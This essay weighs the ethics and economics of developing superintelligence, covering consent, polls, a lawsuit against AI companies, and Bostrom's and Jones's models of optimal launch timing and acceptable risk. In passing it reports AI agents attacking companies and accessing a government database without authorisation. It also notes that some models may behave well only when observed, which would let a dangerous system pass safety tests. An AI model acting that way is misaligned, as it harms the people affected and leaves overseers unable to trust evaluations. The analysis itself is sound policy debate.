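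One objection to the moral case for AI successors is that nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything. A machine civilisation could surpass humans at every task and still contain no one who enjoyed it. High intelligence doesn't guarantee decent goals either. According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system could in principle pursue almost any goal. The comparison with children also fails, because children grow up sharing most of their parents' nature, and a son who killed his parents for their house would not be their rightful heir. Even if the successors were better than us, that would not give them the right to dispossess the people alive now, just as being cleverer does not give one nation the right to conquer another.

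A gentler version avoids most of these objections. Over several generations, people might freely choose to merge with machines, or to leave the world to machines they had good reason to believe were conscious. Sutton allows that the successors could be augmented humans, but people would have to be asked first for the choice to be free.

### Who may take the gamble?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would say no, but Häggström points out that the driver at least asked. The heads of AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks they are risking.

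(The benefits of AI are far larger than five minutes, as he acknowledges. He thinks that the larger stakes and the unknown probability make the case for restraint stronger still.)

Häggström finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. A report concluded that this was very unlikely but that more work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report said that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and also called for further research.

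The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th release. The industry would soon reach that many releases at its 2026 pace.

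A doctor needs each patient's informed consent. Häggström concedes that this rule doesn't fit decisions that affect everyone, because no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. He therefore asks for democratic consent, and in his later criticism of Amodei and Bostrom he specifies "a solid majority of the world's population". He faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

A majority vote is not the individual consent that a doctor needs. If 60% of eight billion people agreed to the risk, the other 3.2 billion would still face it despite having refused. The vote would add legitimacy, because everyone would have had an equal say in a decision that nobody could escape. Democracies offer no more than that on any other question, including war.

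Refusing also has drawbacks. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would gladly accept a large risk for a chance of a cure. A majority that votes to wait decides for them, just as a company that builds superintelligence decides for everyone else. However, people who refuse in 2027 can still agree in 2030, whereas nobody can undo a launch that has killed everyone. Still, those who die in the meantime lose their chance for good, so asking for people's consent does not settle whether they should give it.

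Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people put one another at risk all the time without asking, by driving, for example, or by stopping to chat when they might pass on the flu. Decker concludes that risking other people's lives can't be wrong in itself, so the argument has to be about the size of the risk. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter, but he puts the present risk from AI well into double-digit percentages. Everyday risks are also mutual and subject to laws. Everyone who walks near traffic benefits from roads, and voters can lower the speed limit. A company that builds superintelligence endangers people in countries whose laws don't bind it and whose voters can't remove its directors.

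The most serious practical problem is that there is no procedure for asking humanity. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates political systems, estimates that more than two-thirds of the world's people live in autocracies. A world referendum would need an honest count even in countries that falsify their own election results. Close to a third of humanity is under 18, the voting age in most countries. Somebody would also have to write the question, and how they wrote it could decide the result, because people's estimates of extinction risk change enormously with the answer format.

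James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, rejects the objection that most voters don't understand AI in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema. He argues that people can decide whether to pursue superintelligence without that knowledge, just as they can debate transport policy without knowing how an engine works. He is right that this is a choice about values, but it also depends on how likely disaster is, and experts' estimates of that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Voters would need to hear that disagreement presented fairly.

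Häggström's demand, taken literally, would block superintelligence for as long as there is no world vote, and some people fear that enforcing such a block would itself lead to tyranny. The demand is more useful as a standard to approach. Parliaments could vote on whether to permit the most dangerous projects, countries could ratify a treaty, and randomly chosen citizens could hear both sides and report what they conclude. Any of these would be closer to the consent of humanity than a decision by a company's board, though none would fully achieve it.

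### What the public has said so far

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement doesn't define how much support would be enough or who would measure it. More than 100,000 people signed it, among them Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. The signers chose themselves, so their number is weak evidence of what most people think.

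Polls are better evidence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% of all respondents thought it was developing too slowly. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so it is uncertain whether a majority of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

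*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. AI companies and the White House have often cited competition with China as a reason to develop AI quickly, so their priorities seem to differ from the public's.

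The pollsters did not ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, or what risk people would accept for a cure for cancer. They surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Still, little in the results resembles consent to the present course. It is also unclear whom these voters could elect to change it. Häggström wants elections in which AI is a central issue, but 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle it well.

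### Companies deciding for everyone

The decision now rests mostly with a few companies. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, with access like an employee's. He also wanted AI companies in democracies to agree on common rules. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, answered in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry should not write its own rules. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his business. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf thinks every part of the plan would benefit it.

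Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept these supervisors only because the government requires them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, they will soon apply for the engineers' jobs. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

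METR's assessment of Anthropic this autumn supports part of this criticism. METR worked unpaid, but Anthropic could still redact the report and drop a planned check, which a bank could not do to its regulator. Even so, the public learned more from this limited inspection than it would have without one. Karpf's argument is best read as a case for making such inspections compulsory, which Amodei also wants governments to do. They disagree mainly about who should write the requirements.

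O'Sullivan makes the more radical criticism that warnings about superintelligence are a strategy for gaining power. An executive who says that a dangerous machine is coming whatever anyone does, and that only responsible people should build it, has given a reason for more money, less regulation and less public debate. When tech leaders say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan hears them saying "you can't stop us". Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect the harm that AI already does to warehouse workers, content moderators and people under surveillance.

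He gives OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as an example. OpenAI had set up its nonprofit board to put the company's mission above profit. In its first serious attempt to do that, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his honesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire them. Within days Altman was back and most of the board was gone.

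O'Sullivan argues persuasively against treating AI development as inevitable. People who profit from a project have good reason to describe it as unstoppable, but somebody decides to build each chip factory and start each training run. Still, a warning can serve the person who gives it and be true, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't sell AI and want a worldwide ban. O'Sullivan also wrote before July 2026, when AI agents attacked real companies on their own. Those attacks made it harder to dismiss loss of control as a distraction from present harms. Like many people who fear superintelligence, he would require developers to prove that their systems are safe before release and set international limits on the most dangerous research.

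### The lawsuit against five AI companies

Four nonprofits have gone to court to take the decision away from the AI companies. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

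The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits consider unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also say the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers public health or comfort.

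Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack by OpenAI's agents in July and adds other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of what they are building. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

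The executives' statements are awkward for them, but a company can believe its work is dangerous without breaking the law. The nonprofits will have to persuade a court that an unfair competition statute covers work that might end the world. They also say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work, presumably because the law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property. No court had ruled by mid-November.

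If they won, a single judge would be making a decision that affects everyone, also without humanity's consent. But a judge has to give reasons in public, a higher court can overturn the ruling, and legislators can change the law. By Popper's standard, this makes a court clearly better than a company's board. However, the order would bind only five American companies and would not restrict developers in China.

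Other plaintiffs are asking for less. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. In another lawsuit, however, according to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down.

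## The case for haste on behalf of people alive now

Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026) that delaying superintelligence also puts lives at risk. Most people who propose delaying it through courts, votes or treaties assume that delay is the safe choice. But about 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within this century if nothing changes. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he counts each day's deaths against delay.

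Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Without it, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day and will probably be dead within months. The operation might kill them at once, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. They could wait for a better surgeon, but they might die first. Opponents of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, which differs because the player could put the gun down and go on living.

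Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might come to exist. The choice surprised readers, because his earlier papers did much to make philosophers care about the far future. He says he left the impersonal analysis for later work, which "might never get done".

### Forty years against 1,400

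World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, nobody would age. People's yearly risk of death would then be about 0.07%, the current rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and they could expect to live another 1,400 years.

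Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a chance x of killing everyone. The launch raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't think anyone should accept a 97% risk. When a commenter on the forum LessWrong took the test to mean that they should, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk acceptable could be "highly misleading". The test shows only that life expectancy would rise. It assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good, ignores how the extra years are shared out, and compares only launching now with never launching. Bostrom included it because he had seen opponents of AI claim or hint that such risks would lower life expectancy.

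### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety work. To find the best time, Bostrom uses four quantities:

- m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

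After t years of waiting, the risk has fallen to p = p0 × e^(−rt). Someone who survives the launch can then expect another 1/m1 years of life.

Waiting a little longer has two benefits: people live through the extra time, and the launch becomes safer. It also has a cost, since some people die before the launch and miss the long life it might have given them. For each unit of time,

benefit = 1 + r × p / m1

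cost = m0 × (1 − p) / m1

At the best moment to launch, the two are equal. Solving for p gives the launch threshold, the risk at which people should stop waiting:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The risk takes this long to fall from p0 to the threshold:

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the risk starts below the threshold, t* is negative and the best time is now.

With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the threshold for ending the wait is about 18.6%, whatever the starting risk. The best wait is about 8 months if the risk starts at 20%, and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

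Whether one more year of waiting helps people alive now depends on the level of risk. At 50%, the year's safety work removes 5 percentage points of risk, which adds 70 years to each person's life expectancy (5% of 1,400). The 2.5% chance of dying before the launch subtracts only about 18 years, because half the time the launch would have failed anyway. At 10%, the year's work removes one point, which adds 14 years, and the chance of dying first subtracts about 32.

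The speed of safety work changes the threshold a great deal:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

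(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, an error that a commenter found.)

If safety work is fast, the risk soon becomes low and people launch. They also launch early if the work is very slow, despite the high risk, because waiting achieves little. With progress of 1% a year, the best choice would be to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. This is alarming, since slow progress may also mean that researchers don't understand the system. But it follows from the surgery comparison, because a dying patient gains nothing by waiting for a surgeon who will never improve.

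Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but a higher figure would barely change the result. Even if nobody ever died after a successful launch, the threshold would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if people could expect only 60 years after the launch, the threshold would fall to 6.4%, and the wait from 20% would grow from 8 months to nearly eleven years.

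### How many people die during the wait

The result depends heavily on the death rate before the launch, and Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year is too high for short waits. In a population of eight billion, it would mean 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population.

Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years. Most people die old, so relatively few of those alive today will die in the next few years, and many more will die decades from now. In the model, however, everyone has the same chance of dying every year. This simplifies the mathematics but overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three.

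With the real death rate, the launch threshold drops from 18.6% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait becomes about eleven years at a constant death rate, and somewhat less in practice because the people now alive will get older. That is still a case against waiting many decades, but a much weaker case for launching within months.

Even counting the people who die each day, a delay can be justified. About 62 million people die during a year of waiting, but each percentage point of extinction risk that the delay removes saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile for people alive now if it lowers the risk by about one percentage point.

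### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes what people value, starting with a discount rate, so people care less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count for only about 33, and 40 count for 18. The break-even risk in the simple test falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, people wait longer, because they care less about the centuries they might gain.

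Superintelligence might also make life better. If a year of life after the launch is worth two of today's, people have more to gain and should launch sooner. But even if life afterward would be infinitely good, there is a limit to the risk worth accepting. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, that limit can never exceed 34%. When the possible gain is very large, people care almost only about their chance of getting it, and safety work can improve that chance.

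A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launching superintelligence. If superintelligence only makes life longer, impatient people wait longer to launch, since most of the benefit is far away. If it also makes life much better, they want the improvement to begin soon. When the starting risk is 50% and life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

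The last change is to add risk aversion. Few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom models this by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before. With his middle setting, which he takes from studies in health economics, 35 times as much life is only about 14 times as good. This makes people only slightly more cautious.

The table adds these changes one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year:

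| What people value | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| With life twice as good as well | None | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| With risk aversion as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

None of these changes leads to a wait of many decades, but they still leave launch risks that most people would find shocking, such as a 20% chance of extinction.

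### The old, the sick and the poor

Individuals differ widely from the average. Under the original timing rule, someone with ten expected years left would launch once the risk fell to 48%, and someone with sixty once it fell to 13%. From a starting risk of 50%, the first person would wait about four months and the second almost thirteen years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so they should also prefer an earlier launch.

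Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that their view favours an even earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait for a safer one. He finds that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Bostrom rejects an argument for waiting that treats seventy years as a full life. On that argument, the old have little more to gain, and a reckless launch could take decades from the young. He replies that much of what makes old age unattractive now is illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

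All this assumes that the poor would get the treatments. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them, a scenario one commenter raised, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk in the simple test would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. The billionaires themselves would have as much reason to hurry as before. So the prioritarian case for haste depends on how widely the benefits are likely to be shared, which Bostrom mostly leaves outside the paper.

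### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, people can launch superintelligence whenever they like, but nobody can build it yet. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until a system is ready to launch, and the second is a deliberate pause before the launch.

Safety researchers can study only weaker systems during the first phase, but during the pause they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects them to make very fast progress at first and then slow down as they solve the easier problems.

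In one of his scenarios, the first phase lasts five years, with the risk falling by 10% a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause lasts about three and a half months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. Each pause ends just as a period of fast progress ends, when the risk has fallen to about 8% in the first case and 15% in the second.

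In the same scenario, Bostrom asks what people should do if they can shorten the first phase. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on the starting risk. If the risk starts at 20%, they should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. At 50%, they should still build it immediately but pause for about four years. At 80%, hurrying no longer helps.

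This advice rests on the plausible assumption that progress comes in a burst at the start of the pause, when three and a half months with the finished system remove as much risk as nearly three and a half years of work before it exists. There is less reason to hurry if researchers can learn nearly as much from weaker systems, and hurrying could be disastrous if the finished system is too dangerous to study.

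Someone must also be willing and able to pause once the system exists, when the pressure to launch will be greatest. Bostrom writes that leading developers are only months apart, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Deciding by safety tests

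If people can learn along the way how dangerous a system is, the launch date should depend on what they learn. Bostrom therefore adds tests to the two-phase model. The system's initial risk is unknown but equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its remaining risk. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

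The average of the seven values is 50%. If researchers could run a test at the start, a pass would lower the estimated risk to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. In the five-year scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, Bostrom finds that testing shortens the pause by about two years but slightly raises the risk, because people no longer wait as long to launch systems that look safe.

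The tests work only if a dangerous system can't hide that it is dangerous. A system that behaved well only under observation, as newer Claude models may have done in AISI's replays, would pass every test, and each pass would persuade people to launch sooner. Bostrom's general advice, to decide based on evidence rather than a set date, is still sound. But he probably overstates how much a pass would show about a system clever enough to recognise the test.

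### People who do not exist yet

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, which weighs transition risk against state risk, shows how much Bostrom's conclusion owes to the person-affecting view. It counts only humanity's survival, and its launch threshold is

h / (h + r)

where h is the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity. Bostrom's formula becomes m0 / (m0 + r) if nobody dies after a successful launch. The two formulas are the same except that Binder uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction and Bostrom uses a person's yearly risk of death.

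That is why people should launch when the risk falls to about 1% in Binder's example, where h is 0.1%, but at 18.6% in Bostrom's. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is 29 years in Binder's example and 8 months in Bostrom's.

Binder noticed that this gap could make safety research backfire. Suppose a developer cares only about people alive now, and a new technique lowers the risk from 25% to 15%. The developer would then launch at once, although protecting humanity's long-term survival would require many more years of work.

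In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, attacked the person-affecting view. He compared it to the outlook of someone who would kill others to avoid dying, and called that "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

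Bostrom replied that the view may be one part of a more plausible position, though he does not endorse it as a complete ethics, and that philosophers often work out the consequences of one part at a time. He also said that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Governments, for example, plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone now alive.

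Habryka has the stronger argument, because even a little concern for the future changes the answer a great deal. Another commenter recalculated the timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%.

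That sacrifice would fall most heavily on the people who died during those 11 years, who would lose everything that a successful launch might have given them. Almost a quarter of the people now alive would die in that time at Bostrom's high death rate, and closer to a tenth at the real one.

Häggström objects to how Bostrom presents the argument. He suspects that Bostrom is preparing to make a bold case for speed and then, if anyone objects, claim that he was only exploring one point of view. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, likewise expects people to quote the surgery comparison and forget the conditions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said that he was not especially good at staying "on message". The paper states its limits in its subtitle and conclusion, but it also says without any condition that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and that sentence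 is much easier to remember.

### Would people take the bet?

Häggström thinks that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, and that they would find the offer absurd. He does not favour the kind of paternalism that would impose this bet on them because it would raise their life expectancy.

He gives no survey results, so this is a guess about what people would say, but it's a plausible one. Bostrom's middle setting for risk aversion implies that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining life, which very few people would knowingly do.

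Kulveit argued that the calculation leaves out much of what people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that goes on after them and a world they can understand. He also objected that in Bostrom's surgical comparison, a social planner schedules the operation without regard to the patient's wishes.

Bostrom answered that analysing the costs and benefits of surgery does not take the decision away from the patient. He argues in the paper that people's concern for their children favours waiting, while their concern for their parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel out. As for understanding the world, most people already use devices they can't explain, and AI could explain them better.

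These answers are reasonable, but they address only part of the objection. No obvious opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue, since extinction would not benefit anyone's parents. Bostrom accepts that this wish belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he has not done.

Some commenters thought that Bostrom's critics Habryka and Kulveit overestimate how much people care about the distant future. One cited a study in which participants, when asked simply, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Another pointed out that societies put little effort into extending life, which suggests that people value an extra thousand years less than the model assumes. If so, they would also gain less from superintelligence than Bostrom supposes.

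### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for haste is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine doubled the average remaining life from 40 years to 80, the launch threshold would fall from 18.6% to 10%. If the risk started at 20%, the wait would grow from 8 months to six and a half years.

Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay, even before anyone received the treatment. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. The extra chance of dying during those 50 years would be smaller than the chance of dying over ten years at today's death rates.

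A commenter complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. The criticism is fair because the comparison with a dying patient assumes that no other treatment is on the way. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that new treatments might be too expensive to help most people. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence will speed up that progress, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early.

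Another commenter suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If it has even a small chance of working, people could try for a very long life without endangering anyone else. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but notes that hardly anyone signs up, which he blames on social obstacles and the prospect of waking up cut off from one's old life. Developing better cryonics or longevity medicine would make waiting to launch superhuman AI less harmful to people alive now, and unlike a launch, it would not risk everyone's survival.

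### Many deaths for a few very long lives

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of people who die when superintelligence is launched. A commenter pointed out that the simple test therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, so long as the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

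The objection also applies to the more cautious models, which accept less risk. At the 18.6% threshold, the equivalent bargain would kill about 1.5 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries.

Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also care about equal outcomes, and the lottery would give a few people enormously long lives and leave the others with nothing.

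The first part of this reply fits a government that merely decides not to ban AI better than it fits a company that launches a system it believes could kill everyone. The company can't defend the launch by saying that people were dying anyway, just as a surgeon can't defend operating on an unwilling patient by saying that the patient was dying anyway.

Some outcomes may also be worse than death. Bostrom suggests that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than of extinction, since such a system might not kill everyone. Another commenter feared that the survivors might live in permanent servitude, either to the AI or to whoever controlled it. In the models, a failed launch has a value of zero, the same as death. If some failures would be worse than death, the launch threshold should be lower, by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad those failures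 would be.

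## What economic growth and future generations add to the calculation

Superintelligence could make people much richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concluded that for most people this wealth would justify very little danger, unless the AI also lengthened their lives. Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk, because they would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few years but would never exist if humanity went extinct.

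### How much risk is wealth worth?

In Jones's simplest model, a society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When the society switches the AI off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the tradeoff.

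To compare lives with money, he uses a standard estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American. That is about six times what the average American consumes in a year. At first, then, another year of AI is a good deal. It adds 10% to consumption, while a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption costs only 6%. But a year of life becomes worth more as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, since 1% of that is 10%. In general, they should stop when

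value of a year of life / yearly consumption = g / δ

where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the AI's yearly hazard rate.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

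With logarithmic utility, the left side of the equation is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, the left side is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today's, so the society stops after four and a half years.

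| Risk aversion | Years the AI runs | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, nobody in the table should ever switch it on. The first year's risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the AI would add only 10%. So doubling one made-up number changes the best choice under logarithmic utility from forty years of AI to none.

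*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) takes 1.5 as a central estimate of risk aversion from the economic literature. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, that level of risk aversion would mean running the AI for about eight years and accepting an 8% chance of extinction.

People with less money have more to gain. By Jones's formula, someone with a risk aversion of 2 who consumes half as much as the average American would run the AI for eleven years, at a total risk of 11%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones also points out that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, the people building AI would keep going long after most others wanted to stop.

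The model assumes that economic growth stops when the AI is shut down, which makes AI look better than it should. An EA Forum post that borrows the paper's title, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, assumes instead that the economy keeps growing at 2% a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, this change cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at launch, after which growth is faster forever. In one case he considers, a singularity makes everyone infinitely rich at once. With a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than an average American's year today, counting death as zero. That gain alone would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction, but ordinary growth would eventually provide half of it anyway, so the highest acceptable risk is about 7%. With logarithmic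 utility, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust the one-in-three figure too.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the danger grows with the economy. If risk aversion is above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, no matter how fast AI makes the economy grow.

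### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at launch that people should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
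| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Rich people soon have all the televisions they want, but they still want to live longer. Jones (2025) says in his slides that only a person's total risk of dying matters, whether from cancer or from AI.

Most of the increase comes from the death rate, which Jones assumes AI would cut from 1% to 0.5% a year. He also discounts the future by 1% a year, so people's future years are worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years today without AI and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 67 with it. A 25% risk of extinction reduces the 67 back to 50. Faster growth accounts for the few points above 25%.

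Like Bostrom's simple test, Jones's calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it credits AI with every medical advance that people might otherwise make more slowly or more safely. Jones acknowledges that safety work could lower the risk first, and that it may be best to wait until it does.

The EA Forum post tests this with a six-month pause that cuts the AI's yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most of its cases the pause does more harm than good, because it delays very fast growth. The post originally found longer pauses worthwhile in only a few cases, but a correction in August 2025 added more.

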